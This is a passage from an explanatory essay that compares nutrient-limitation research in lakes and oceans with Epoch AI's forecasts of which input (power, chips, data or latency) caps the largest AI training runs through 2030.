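Algal biomass averaged 9.3 grams per cubic metre over the 37 years and did not differ significantly between the periods, but the species changed. Within weeks of the 1975 cut, cyanobacteria that can use nitrogen gas appeared in large numbers. From 1990 they made up more than half of the algal biomass in every year but one.

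The exception was 1996, when grazing rather than a nutrient limited the algae. The researchers had put pike in the lake in 1993–94, and by 1996 the pike had eaten all the small fish. Water fleas, which the small fish had kept scarce, multiplied and grazed the algae down to 1.5 grams per cubic metre, the lowest figure in the experiment, although the lake had received its usual phosphorus. *Emergence of nutrient co-limitation through movement in stoichiometric meta-ecosystems* (Marleau, Guichard and Loreau, 2015) presents a model in which adding nutrients to an isolated lake where grazers control the algae produces more grazers and leaves the amount of algae unchanged.

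Lake 227 had no matched untreated lake for comparison, and the amount of algae in it varied greatly from year to year, reaching 39 grams per cubic metre in 1982, so a significance test could miss a moderate fall in the average. The experiment is strong evidence that the blooms continued after nitrogen was no longer added, but weaker evidence that stopping it made no difference.

### How a lake can make up missing nitrogen

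In spring, Lake 227 contains enough dissolved nitrogen for many kinds of algae to grow. The researchers add so much phosphorus that the algae use up this nitrogen by early summer. Most species then stop growing, but some cyanobacteria form heterocysts, specialised cells that turn nitrogen gas into ammonium, a process called nitrogen fixation. The gas dissolves into the water from the air, so these cyanobacteria can keep growing until they run out of something else, usually phosphorus.

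When the cyanobacteria die and decay, they release nitrogen that algae without heterocysts can use. Some of this nitrogen sinks into the mud and returns to the water in later years. Phosphorus has no similar source, because the air contains almost none. *Nitrogen Limitation of Pond Ecosystems on the Plains of Eastern Colorado* (Mischler, Taylor and Townsend, 2014) notes that this is why ecologists commonly treat phosphorus as the nutrient that ultimately limits fresh water.

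The minimum rule can describe such a lake if its nitrogen supply includes what the cyanobacteria fix:

growth = min(P/p, (N + F)/n)

P and N are the phosphorus and nitrogen that enter from outside, p and n are the amounts of each in one unit of algae, and F is the nitrogen added by fixation. Unlike the other supplies, F rises when nitrogen is scarce, which the barrel picture does not allow for.

Whether cutting the nitrogen that enters a lake reduces algae depends on how much nitrogen the lake's cyanobacteria can fix. Suppose a lake receives enough phosphorus for 100 units of algae and enough nitrogen for 40. If the cyanobacteria can fix enough nitrogen for another 80 units, the lake will grow 100. It will still grow 100 if the incoming nitrogen is halved, because fixation will rise to replace what was lost. If they can fix enough for only 50 units, the lake will grow 90, and halving the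 incoming nitrogen will reduce this to 70.

The rates measured in Lake 227 suggest that nitrogen fixation supplied most, but not all, of the nitrogen the algae needed. Fixing two grams per square metre over 5 hectares adds 100 kilograms a year, almost as much as the 110 kilograms a year that researchers stopped adding in 1990. Algae that used all the phosphorus added in a year would need about 170 kilograms of nitrogen, so the other 70 would have to come from rain, runoff and the lake bed.

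### Does fixation close the gap?

Scott and McCarthy (2010), in *Nitrogen fixation may not balance the nitrogen pool in lakes*, analysed the same 37 years of data as Schindler's team and reached the opposite conclusion, that fixation had not replaced the missing fertiliser nitrogen. They examined trends within periods instead of comparing period averages, and found that total nitrogen and chlorophyll fell after 1990 and that algal biomass clearly fell from 1997 to 2005. They concluded that controlling nitrogen as well as phosphorus could reduce eutrophication.

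Schindler's own team reports the fall in total nitrogen, so it is not in doubt. It shows that the lake was not steadily building up a store of fixed nitrogen after 1990, although his account of recycling might lead one to expect that it would. However, total nitrogen fell to almost the same level as in the early 1970s, when the lake was receiving up to 308 kilograms of nitrogen a year.

The decline in algae is harder to interpret. Chlorophyll is a poor measure of algal biomass, because algae short of nitrogen contain less chlorophyll per gram. The nine-year decline in biomass itself avoids that problem, but it began just after the upheaval among the fish and water fleas. The researchers also added about a third more phosphorus than usual in 1998, which could have made the lake unusually green early in the period. Nitrogen fixation was highest at the end of the period, so the cyanobacteria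 may still have been adjusting.

Schindler replied to his critics that fixation does not have to meet the algae's whole demand every year, because the lake reuses nitrogen it already holds. In Lake Victoria in East Africa, fixation supplied only 20% of the algae's daily needs but 70% of the new nitrogen entering the lake each year. In *Biological Nitrogen Fixation Prevents the Response of a Eutrophic Lake*, Higgins, Paterson and colleagues extended the Lake 227 record to 46 years and again concluded that fixation had kept the lake from responding to the nitrogen cut. Schindler co-wrote that paper, so it was not an independent check.

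The broader objection is that Lake 227 may be unusual. Paerl, Scott and colleagues (2016) point out in *It Takes Two to Tango* that lakes also lose nitrogen. Microbes in oxygen-free mud turn nitrate into nitrogen gas (denitrification). Eutrophication speeds this up by supplying more dead algae and using up oxygen. Phosphorus does not escape as a gas, so it tends to stay in the lake. A lake could therefore be short of nitrogen every year indefinitely. Nitrogen fixation also takes a lot of energy, and many of the worst blooms consist of *Microcystis*, a toxic cyanobacterium that can't fix nitrogen.

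Mischler and colleagues studied ponds on the plains of Colorado where nitrogen fixation failed to keep up with the phosphorus-rich water arriving from farms and sewage works. In bottles of water from 17 ponds and an irrigation ditch, algae responded to nitrogen in 11 cases and to phosphorus in 2. The tests lasted less than six days, so Schindler's objection to short tests applies. But the researchers also measured fixation directly and found little in most of the ponds, probably because the water still contained nitrate. They sampled only once, in July, and cyanobacteria might have fixed more later in the summer.

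Paerl and colleagues also compiled 20 whole-lake experiments from Canada, Alaska and Scandinavia. On average, the response to nitrogen and phosphorus together was about two and a half times the response to nitrogen alone. They report that each nutrient often stimulated some growth by itself, but the pair stimulated much more. This agrees with the pooled short-term experiments. However, the doses differed between lakes, and Schindler had already called the early results from some of these lakes misleading. In one of them, Lake 261, researchers added only phosphorus from 1973 to 1976. Algae and total nitrogen at least doubled over those four years and might have kept rising if the experiment had continued.

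The best evidence for Schindler's side comes from lakes where people reduced phosphorus. The University of Alberta's 2016 news release *Scientists urge governments to decrease phosphorus inputs to reduce algal blooms* cites 37 long-term studies of whole lakes in nine countries in which phosphorus control reduced blooms. Paerl and colleagues answer that measures against one nutrient usually reduce both nitrogen and phosphorus, so nobody can be sure which reduction helped. That is a fair objection to many of these cases, but not to Lake Washington near Seattle. After the city diverted its sewage in the 1960s, algae declined in proportion to phosphorus while nitrate accumulated in the water. Algae short of nitrogen would have used that nitrate.

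Evidence from lakes where people cut nitrogen is scarcer. In 2012 Schindler wrote that no documented case showed nitrogen control curing eutrophication in an estuary. Paerl and colleagues cite Tampa Bay in Florida, where a 60% cut in nitrogen reduced blooms and more than doubled water clarity. The measures included better sewage treatment and less fertiliser, which probably reduced phosphorus too, so the effects of the two nutrients are hard to separate, as in many of Schindler's cases.

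Schindler cites an estimate that meeting European targets for the Baltic Sea would cost 3.1 billion euros if governments controlled both nitrogen and phosphorus, and at most 0.43 billion if they controlled only phosphorus. But nitrogen that flows out of a lake can feed blooms in the sea, which Paerl and colleagues count as a separate reason to control it.

In 2026 researchers still disagreed about how much missing nitrogen cyanobacteria can replace, and where, though few doubted that they can replace some or that cutting phosphorus works in many lakes. Shatwell and Köhler's study of a lake's long-term response to less nitrogen cites evidence that fixation often meets only a small part of the yearly need, and that fixed nitrogen can build up only if water stays in the lake long enough. Water stays for about four years in Lake 227, which was still receiving phosphorus without nitrogen when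 the 2025 study of the Ontario lakes appeared. *Spatial and temporal variation in nitrogen fixation and its importance to phytoplankton* (Hayes, Patoine and colleagues, 2018) notes that there are few estimates of how much of the algae's nitrogen demand fixation meets. Measuring fixation and denitrification in the same lakes over many years would do more to settle the dispute than further short tests.

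### Iron in the open ocean

In large parts of the ocean, including the Southern Ocean and the equatorial Pacific, surface water contains plenty of nitrate and phosphate but few algae. Between 1993 and 2009, researchers spread dissolved iron over about a dozen patches of such water and tracked the patches by ship for weeks. In the 1995 IronEx II experiment, they added about 450 kilograms of iron to roughly 70 square kilometres of the equatorial Pacific. Chlorophyll rose about twentyfold within ten days.

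One nutrient can have such a large effect only if the others are in surplus, so this result is among the clearest evidence for a single limiting factor. The blooms did not last. In IronEx II, the algae declined after the researchers stopped adding iron, because the iron soon disappeared from the surface water. In the Gulf of Alaska in 2002, a bloom ended on day 18, after the algae had run short first of iron and then of silicic acid, the dissolved silicon from which diatoms build their shells. That sequence suggests serial limitation, but no one fertilised a second patch with both nutrients to confirm it.

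During the LOHAFEX experiment in the Southern Ocean in 2009, animals limited the bloom. The water contained too little silicic acid for diatoms to multiply, and small crustaceans ate much of the other algae. A second dose of iron had no further effect. Currents also stretched fertilised patches and mixed them with the surrounding water, which diluted the iron and algae but sometimes brought in fresh silicic acid.

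These open-water experiments lasted only weeks, so they show what limits the algae now but not how much algae the ocean would grow if extra iron arrived every year for decades.

### Proximate and ultimate limitation

Ecologists call these two kinds of limit proximate and ultimate. Adding the proximate limiting nutrient raises growth now, while the supply of the ultimate limiting nutrient sets growth over years or longer. The oceanographer Toby Tyrrell used the terms in a 1999 model of the sea, and Vitousek and colleagues applied the distinction to ecosystems more generally in 2010.

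Tyrrell's model contains ordinary algae and nitrogen-fixing ones. The fixers grow more slowly, so they persist only where nitrogen is scarce enough to hold back their competitors. Extra nitrate makes the ordinary algae grow faster at first, but it also removes the fixers' advantage, so fixation falls and total growth eventually returns to its old level. Extra phosphate lets the fixers add nitrogen until both groups have more of it. In the model, nitrogen is therefore the proximate limit and phosphorus the ultimate one.

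This result depends on nitrogen fixers being able to fix more nitrogen when phosphate is added. Berggren and colleagues note that fixers need a lot of iron and molybdenum, so where iron is scarce, extra phosphate may have little effect. In that case iron could be the ultimate limit, even though algae in a bottle respond to nitrogen.

The two limits differed in the Stockholm Archipelago, a brackish part of the Baltic. In the early 1970s, its summer algae showed signs of extreme nitrogen shortage, which would have been a reason to remove nitrogen. Swedish sewage works then removed only phosphorus, and chlorophyll fell from 30 to about 16 micrograms per litre, according to the 2008 paper by Schindler and colleagues.

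Short tests can also find co-limitation where only one nutrient matters in the long run. Suppose a lake receives enough phosphorus each year for 100 units of algae but only enough nitrogen for 60, and cyanobacteria fix the nitrogen for the other 40. By late summer the algae have used up both nutrients. An experimenter then adds nitrogen, phosphorus or both, in amounts sufficient for 100 more units, first to bottles of this water and then to the lake every year. The cyanobacteria have no time to respond in the bottles, so more algae grow only when both nutrients are added. In the lake, the cyanobacteria can fix as much nitrogen as the algae need, so adding phosphorus alone is enough.

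| Test | Neither | Nitrogen alone | Phosphorus alone | Both | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle, after a few days | 100 | 100 | 100 | 200 | Simultaneous co-limitation |
| Lake, after several years | 100 | 100 | 200 | 200 | Single limitation by phosphorus |

Both results are correct. When the lake gets extra phosphorus, its cyanobacteria fix enough nitrogen from the air to match it, so adding nitrogen only replaces what they would have fixed.

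Lake Erie seems to show the same pattern. Marleau and colleagues, citing a study of the huge 2011 bloom, report evidence that nitrogen and phosphorus co-limit the algae during blooms, but that phosphorus controls how much the blooms produce over the long term. Consistent with this, algae in the Great Lakes declined to the target levels or below after Canada and the United States limited phosphorus under agreements of 1972 and 1978.

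But fixation may not be the reason, because *Microcystis*, which dominates Erie's recent blooms, cannot fix nitrogen. A simpler explanation is that over the year Erie receives more nitrogen than its algae need, and runs short only in late summer. Schindler and colleagues report that the ratio of nitrogen to phosphorus in the Great Lakes has stayed well above what algae need. They attribute the return of the blooms to phosphorus from farmland, more of which now arrives in a form that algae can use.

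Paerl and colleagues reply that this explanation overlooks the nitrogen that *Microcystis* needs to grow and to make its toxins. In February 2016 the two governments agreed to cut phosphorus entering Lake Erie by a further 40%, but set no target for nitrogen. If blooms shrink in proportion to phosphorus while nitrate stays plentiful, that will support Schindler's view. If they don't, the result will take longer to interpret, because lakes have taken between 5 and 30 years to respond to past phosphorus cuts.

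## How forecasts of the largest AI training run use the lowest ceiling

Lake managers can test a suspected limit by cutting one nutrient for several years, but forecasters can't experiment on a training run that no developer has attempted. They therefore rely on a single-bottleneck estimate, which takes the lowest ceiling as the limit.

The main example is Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (Sevilla, 2024), published in August 2024. The compute used in the largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, the largest run in 2030 would use 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times as much as OpenAI's GPT-4. The paper examines whether power, chips, data or latency would stop this growth sooner.

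### Four ceilings for 2030

The table gives their estimates for 2030. They considered each range 80% likely to contain the true figure. An H100 equivalent is the computing power of one H100, Nvidia's most advanced widely used AI chip in 2024. Developers train language models on tokens, which are pieces of text about three-quarters of a word long.

| Input | Expected supply | Ceiling in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
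| Power at a single campus | 1–5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across a network of data centres | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Bandwidth between those data centres | 4–20 petabits per second | 3 × 10²⁹ to 2 × 10³¹ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100 equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 450 trillion to 23 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | Not a supply | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

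The forecasters first estimated how much power a larger run would need. Meta had trained Llama 3.1 405B with about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, on 16,000 H100s that needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be 5,000 times larger. But they expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, less precise arithmetic to double the efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power requirement by a factor of 24, so the larger run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or roughly 6 gigawatts (GW).

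US data centres had a capacity of about 40 GW, which would grow to 90 GW by 2030 at 15% a year. Uses other than AI would take about 60 GW of that and leave 30 GW. The best-supplied company might control a third of the remainder and put 80% of its share into one run, or about 8 GW. This is slightly more than the run needs, but the estimate ranges from 2 to 45 GW because the growth rates are uncertain.

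Epoch AI estimated chip supply in a similar way. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would occupy nearly 20 million H100 equivalents for six months. Advanced packaging (the step that joins processors to memory) and high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory beside the processor) limited production in 2024. Epoch AI expected output to grow by 30% to 100% a year. After allowing for rival companies and for the chips that serve existing models to users, its middle estimate for 2030 was 100 million H100 equivalents, enough for a run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

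For data, the forecasters relied on a finding known as Chinchilla scaling. It holds that developers get the most from their computing power when they train a model on about 20 tokens for each of its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Each parameter takes about 6 FLOP per token, so

FLOP = 6 × (tokens/20) × tokens = 0.3 × tokens²

The indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of text, which gives a ceiling of 7.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Doubling the data would quadruple the ceiling, because the model could double in size too. Estimates of usable data, including images and video, differ by a factor of about 50. Because the ceiling grows with the square of the data, the resulting ceilings differ by a factor of more than 2,500.

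The latency limit is the largest training run that developers can finish in a fixed period, because they must process batches of data one after another and each batch takes a minimum time. More chips can't shorten that minimum, because signals need time to pass between chips and through each layer of the model. Developers can put more tokens into each batch, but beyond a certain size extra tokens improve the model very little. The forecasters started from batches of 60 million tokens, the size they believed OpenAI had used for GPT-4, and assumed that batches could grow as models did.

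Epoch AI's 2024 forecast left out a related limit, the time chips spend moving data in and out of memory, though Epoch expected it to matter more than latency on current hardware. According to the summary in Longterm Wiki's *Data movement bottlenecks to large-scale model training*, another Epoch AI paper found that data movement makes runs above about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP inefficient on current hardware. That is a tenth of the size forecast in 2024. Larger runs would still be possible, and chips will change by 2030, but an estimate based on a single bottleneck can be too high if it omits an input.

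### From four ceilings to one number

Epoch AI concluded that the four ceilings, "considered together", allow runs of up to about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. It expected power to bind first and chips second. It published code for the model but gave no formula in the text for this last step. The strict single-bottleneck version would be

largest run = min(power, chips, data, latency)

The logarithmic midpoints of the published ranges are about 2 × 10²⁹ for power, 7 × 10²⁹ for chips, 3 × 10³⁰ for data and 2 × 10³¹ for latency. The lowest, power, matches both the published conclusion and the size that the fourfold trend would reach in 2030.

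However, the minimum of several uncertain numbers tends to be lower than the lowest of their middle values. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ is possible only if all four ceilings are at least that high. If each ceiling follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with 80% of the probability inside the published range, the power ceiling has a 50% chance of being high enough, the chip ceiling about 80%, the data ceiling 82% and the latency ceiling almost 100%. If the four are also independent, the chance that all are high enough is about one in three, and the largest run with an even chance of being possible falls to about 10²⁹.

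If the ceilings instead rise and fall together, the chance returns to 50%, which is still lower than the conclusion that such runs will "likely be feasible" suggests. That wording may be right, however, because the forecasters called their supply estimates conservative. For example, they assumed that power for data centres would grow no faster than utilities and independent analysts forecast, although a determined developer could pay for new power stations.

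### Where the model departs from a bare minimum

The power ceiling in the table combines several estimates. A developer can train at one campus, or spread the run over a network of data centres that exchange results. The network needs both electricity and bandwidth, so the model takes the lower of those two ceilings. It then takes the higher of the two routes:

power ceiling = max(single campus, min(network power, network bandwidth))

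Suppose one campus can support a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, while a network has enough electricity for 10³⁰ FLOP but only enough bandwidth for 10²⁹. The minimum of all three limits is 10²⁹, but the formula gives 2 × 10²⁹ because the developer can use the single campus instead of the network. Liebig's barrel has no equivalent of this choice.

Epoch AI also assumed a correlation of 0.5 between growth in data-centre power and growth in chip production, because companies that invest heavily in chips will probably invest in power too. This makes scenarios in which both ceilings are high, or both are low, more likely.

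Other correlations concern the length of a run, which the forecasters assumed would be between two and nine months. They reasoned that developers short of power or chips will train for longer. A longer run can make up for a shortage of either, up to a point. By their estimate, a 5 GW campus could support about 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days and 2 × 10²⁹ in just over 300. Developers are unlikely to train for much longer than that, because a rival who starts later can use better chips and methods.

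Two of the published correlations don't seem to match this reasoning. If scarce power leads to longer runs, power growth and run length should be negatively correlated, but the published correlation is +0.5. The correlation between chip production and run length is also +0.5. Suppose a developer has either 4 GW or 16 GW and trains for either two months or eight. If the longer run goes with the smaller supply, both cases give 32 gigawatt-months of training. If it goes with the larger supply, the cases give 8 and 128. Unless the code reverses the sign, the published ranges for power and chips are therefore wider than the stated reasoning justifies. The correlation between run length and improvements in chip efficiency, −0.7, does have the expected sign.

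Data allows a different kind of substitution. The forecasters acknowledge in a note that developers who run out of data can train a larger model on the same data, though less efficiently. Their ceiling of 7.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP assumes 500 trillion tokens and 25 trillion parameters. With ten times as many parameters and the same data, the run would take 7.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, well above the published conclusion. The forecasters suggest that developers might depart from the usual ratio of data to parameters by a factor of up to 3,000 before further scaling improves the model at only a tenth of the normal rate. They set this possibility aside for simplicity, so their data ceiling is the largest run that uses data and parameters in the most efficient proportion, whereas their latency ceiling is much closer to a physical limit.

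Developers can also use computing power to make training data. The forecasters estimated that generating a synthetic dataset of suitable quality would take about as much computation as training on it. If this worked in most fields, a shortage of data would double the computation a model needs but would not set a fixed limit. The forecasters considered the evidence too mixed, so they left synthetic data out of the ceiling.

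Finally, they thought that power, the input they expected to limit training first, might be easier to expand than chip production. They estimated that by 2030 the infrastructure to power the chips would cost about 40% as much as the chips, and that developers could add gas or solar power within three to five years of deciding to. But transmission lines take about ten years, and new plants in the United States had recently waited an average of five years for a grid connection. The power ceiling therefore depends on decisions that developers, utilities and regulators have not yet made.

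### A calculator that names Liebig's law

A Stanford course website has a much simpler calculator that applies "Liebig's Law of the Minimum" to computing. Students set yearly growth rates for four inputs, and the calculator reports the lowest as the growth rate of the whole supply. The defaults are 45% for chip production, 28% for memory bandwidth, 15% for energy and 35% for networks, so energy is the bottleneck and supply grows by 15% a year, while demand grows by 310%. If a student raises energy growth to 50%, memory bandwidth becomes the bottleneck.

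Liebig's law is about the input in shortest supply, which isn't always the one growing most slowly. Suppose there is enough power for 100 units of computing, growing by 15% a year, but only enough chips for 50 units, growing by 45%. The calculator would treat power as the bottleneck because it grows more slowly. But chips are scarcer, so computing grows by 45% a year for about three years, until both inputs can support 152 units and power becomes the limit.

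The growth rates also measure different things. The chip figure is for total computing power, while the energy figure is for electricity. Epoch AI reports that the energy efficiency of leading AI chips has improved by 40% a year. At that rate, 15% more electricity each year would support 61% more computing, which is no slower than the default growth rate for chips. The memory figure covers improvements to each chip but not the growing number of chips.

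The course page calls the calculator a "pedagogical toy" and lists some of its faults. Its inputs depend on one another, since more chips need more energy, and several factors can partly constrain a real system at once. The second point means the minimum rule itself may be wrong for computing, but the calculator has no setting for that possibility.

### Changes to the forecast in 2025

Epoch AI returned to the question in 2025 in *AI in 2030*, a report that Google DeepMind commissioned. This time the forecasters extended current trends and asked what might interrupt them, instead of calculating a separate ceiling for each input. If those trends continued, the largest run would reach about 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, half the earlier figure, and need about 10 GW of power. The forecasters discussed investment, data, power, chips and latency, and thought none was clearly an obstacle, though they considered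 investment a key uncertainty because it affects all the others.

The new figures imply more than three times as much power per FLOP as the 2024 forecast, which gave 6 GW for a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Shorter runs could explain most of the difference. In 2024 the forecasters expected runs to grow to three times the length of Llama's 72 days, or about seven months. By 2025, reports suggested that runs had settled at around two months. Finishing the same run in two months instead of seven takes about 3.6 times as much power and as many chips, so the shorter length lowers both ceilings by that factor.

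In a white paper with the American research institute EPRI, Epoch AI estimated that the largest runs would draw 4 to 16 GW in 2030. This is a forecast of demand, and the two organizations did not model in detail whether utilities could supply the power. They noted that limits on the length of runs might slow the growth of computation instead of raising power use. They also considered more than 50 GW of AI capacity plausible in the United States by 2030, compared with the 30 GW in the 2024 calculation.

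The outlook for data changed too. *AI in 2030* warned that training runs could use up the stock of public human-written text before 2027. But the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained its R1 model to reason using human-made problems totaling tens of millions of tokens. The model generated trillions of tokens from these problems and learned from them. If more training takes this form, the amount of data will depend largely on the supply of computing power, and a separate ceiling for data will matter less.

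The four ceilings don't include the time between planning a project and using the result, which Epoch AI added as a constraint in a newsletter. This delay is longer for larger investments because they require slower kinds of construction.

| What the developer must do | Investment in computing | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
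| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Have a chip factory upgraded | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Have a new advanced chip factory built | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in computing power adds roughly a year to the lead time. Investors want to see returns from one stage before they pay for the next, so longer lead times slow the whole sequence. If the trend at the time had continued, a developer would have had a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but the newsletter expected lead times to delay this until about 2035. Some projects are much faster (xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days), and the newsletter notes that the extra delay may be smaller than it estimates.

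Lead times also affect which ceilings people can still raise. A chip factory begun in late 2026 would produce little or nothing before the end of 2030, while a power plant begun at the same time could open in 2028 or 2029. For a run in 2030, the chip ceiling therefore becomes fixed sooner than the power ceiling.

### How the inputs stood in 2026

Supplies of power and chips have grown roughly as forecast in 2024, or faster. The 2024 forecast implied that US capacity for AI would grow from 3 GW at the end of 2023 to about 6.5 GW two years later. In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported that AI chips worldwide needed more than 10 GW. Epoch AI's *AI chips* describes customs records that suggest 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States, which would put the US share above 7 GW. By July 2026, according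 to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, AI was drawing tens of gigawatts worldwide.

The 2024 forecast assumed that chip production would grow by 30% to 100% a year and that chip performance would improve by 44% a year. Together these rates multiply the total computing power of new chips by 1.9 to 2.9 each year. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the actual factor had been about 2.5 since 2024, down from roughly 6 in 2023. A factor of 2.5 means growth of 150% a year, far above the 45% that the Stanford calculator assumes.

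The assumption about how much of the supply one run can use has proved less accurate. In 2024 Epoch AI expected the largest run to take about 26% of the available supply. *AI in 2030* put the actual share at about 2.5% of installed computing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, with 1.9 GW of capacity, used only 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI chips at the end of 2025 for all its research, training and services. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, but its AI laboratory probably used less than half of Google's share.

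A low share lowers the ceilings for power and chips today, but it also leaves room for the share to grow. Training runs have been growing about 4.5-fold a year and installed computing power 2.3-fold. At those rates, the largest run's share would rise from 2.5% to 26% in about three and a half years. After that, runs could grow only about as fast as the total supply. Epoch AI similarly argues that once the leading developers have absorbed most of the world's chips, chip production will limit how fast those companies can grow. For them to keep growing fourfold a year, spending on AI infrastructure, already close to a trillion dollars a year, would then have to more than double annually.

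Training competes for chips with inference, the running of finished models for users. According to figures reported in *AI in 2030*, inference takes 60% to 80% of developers' computing, whereas the 2024 forecast assumed that developers would put about 80% into training. A May 2026 study listed in Epoch AI's *AI scaling* found that demand for inference appeared to be growing much faster than supply.

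The largest known training run as of July 2026, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. To reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by mid-2030, the largest run would have to grow about 4.5-fold a year, slightly less than the average of fivefold since 2020. Developers no longer publish much about their largest models, so someone may already have completed a larger run.

Hardware alone probably doesn't explain why the largest known run isn't larger. The largest known data centre at that time, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in Indiana, had a power capacity of 1.1 GW and a computing capacity of 700,000 H100 equivalents. By the 2024 forecast's conversion, that site could complete a run of about 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP in six months, or 3 × 10²⁷ in two months. Even the smaller figure is six times the size of Grok 4's run. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has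 doubled every seven months since August 2024. Developers may prefer to use their chips to run experiments, serve customers or train several smaller models.

Money may also limit the largest training runs. The 2024 forecast estimated that the hardware for a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would cost around $200 billion, but left open whether anyone would pay for it. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of that year. The companies can borrow, so this isn't a fixed limit, but further growth would depend more on lenders and investors.

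### Power or chips?

Sources disagree about which input was scarcest in 2026. According to the Stanford course page, chip production expanded in 2025–2026 and power for data centres struggled to keep pace. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) of SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, argue that packaging and power had been constraints earlier, but that by March 2026 the main shortage was of silicon.

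The first bottleneck Chiam and colleagues identify is the supply of N3 wafers from the Taiwanese company TSMC. Wafers are the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips, and N3 is an advanced process for making them. All the main families of AI chips were moving to N3 in 2026. Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI would take just under 60% of N3 output that year and 86% in 2027, leaving less for phones and personal computers. TSMC couldn't quickly increase N3 output because it had run out of suitable factory space.

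Memory was the next constraint. If phone makers gave up a quarter of their N3 wafers, TSMC could make about 700,000 more of Nvidia's Rubin chips, but each would still need high-bandwidth memory, which takes about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary memory. Manufacturers had little reason to switch more production to it, because shortages had made ordinary memory about as profitable. Buyers could change this by paying more for high-bandwidth memory, and weaker phone sales would also free some capacity. But a 10% fall in sales of consumer devices would cut total demand for DRAM, the main type of computer memory, by only about 3%. SemiAnalysis also attributes the shortage to a slower trend, in which memory cells have become so small and hold so few electrons that engineers struggle to fit more of them on a chip.

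Chiam and colleagues report that TSMC planned its packaging capacity around the limited supply of N3 wafers, since extra packaging capacity would be useless without chips to package. Packaging, which constrained production in 2024, was still tight but no longer the main bottleneck.

For 2026, the case that chips are the lowest ceiling is better documented than the case for power. Chiam and colleagues give estimates for particular factories and products, although these estimates come from commercial models that outsiders can't easily check. The Stanford page presents its claim about power as a scenario for students to try and gives no measurements. Epoch AI also reports, in an overview updated in November 2026, that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply.

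Chip rental prices rose by about 30% in 2026, according to Epoch AI, and Chiam and colleagues found that even chips almost two generations old were becoming more expensive to rent. These increases don't show whether chips or electricity is the limiting input. A rented chip is already installed and has electricity, so a shortage of either would raise its rental price.

A chip shortage in 2026 does not refute the forecast that power would be the tightest limit in 2030. TSMC is building more factory space, and chips could become plentiful again before the grid can supply enough power. SemiAnalysis's founder has compared the moving bottleneck to a game of whack-a-mole and does not consider power the ultimate constraint, according to Wallstreetcn's *The hottest chip research institution! SemiAnalysis founder* (2026).

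A better test would be to check which resource sits idle. If power is scarcer, delivered chips should sit unused until electricity arrives, and if chips are scarcer, finished data centres should have spare power and empty racks. The little available evidence suggests that chips are scarcer. Epoch AI notes that CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, took about three months to install new hardware in early 2025 but only weeks by the end of the year. A severe power shortage would probably have lengthened that delay, unless CoreWeave had timed its orders to match the electricity it could get.

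## What the ecological record implies for these forecasts

If each ceiling is a true upper bound, no training run can exceed the lowest one, regardless of what experiments on crops and lakes have found. A run needs enough power, chips, data and time for its full size, so if power could never support more than 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, a run of 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be impossible.

This defence holds even without the minimum rule, because under Baule's product and the reciprocal formula, growth also never exceeds what the scarcest input could support if all the others were plentiful. In the soil where nitrogen alone would have allowed 75% of the maximum yield, Baule's formula gave 66%. If training runs followed such a formula, the lowest ceiling would overestimate the largest run but would still be a correct upper limit.

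Epoch AI's published ceilings are conservative estimates of what one developer could obtain, not upper bounds of this kind. For chips, the forecasters also estimated something closer to a real bound by supposing that TSMC used all its capacity for processes of 5 nanometres and below to make AI chips until 2030. That raises the chip ceiling from between 10²⁹ and 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP to between 10³⁰ and 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. They made no such estimate for power, but their figures allow a rough one. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP needs about 6 GW, and they expected American data centres of all kinds to have up to 90 GW by 2030. A run that used all 90 GW could reach 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

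Bounds this generous are safe but of little use for forecasting. The published ceilings are more useful because they also include predictions of how much of each input's supply one developer will get. Those predictions can be too high or too low, because they depend on people's choices and on whether getting more of one input leaves less of another.

The Stanford calculator uses the name of Liebig's law but none of the later evidence about it, and no published work seems to apply that evidence to training runs. Applying it here is therefore inference, which worked examples can illustrate but not confirm. Each of the barrel model's assumptions can fail for a training run: that the need for each input is fixed, that no input can replace another, and that the supplies are independent.

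### Arguments for one bottleneck

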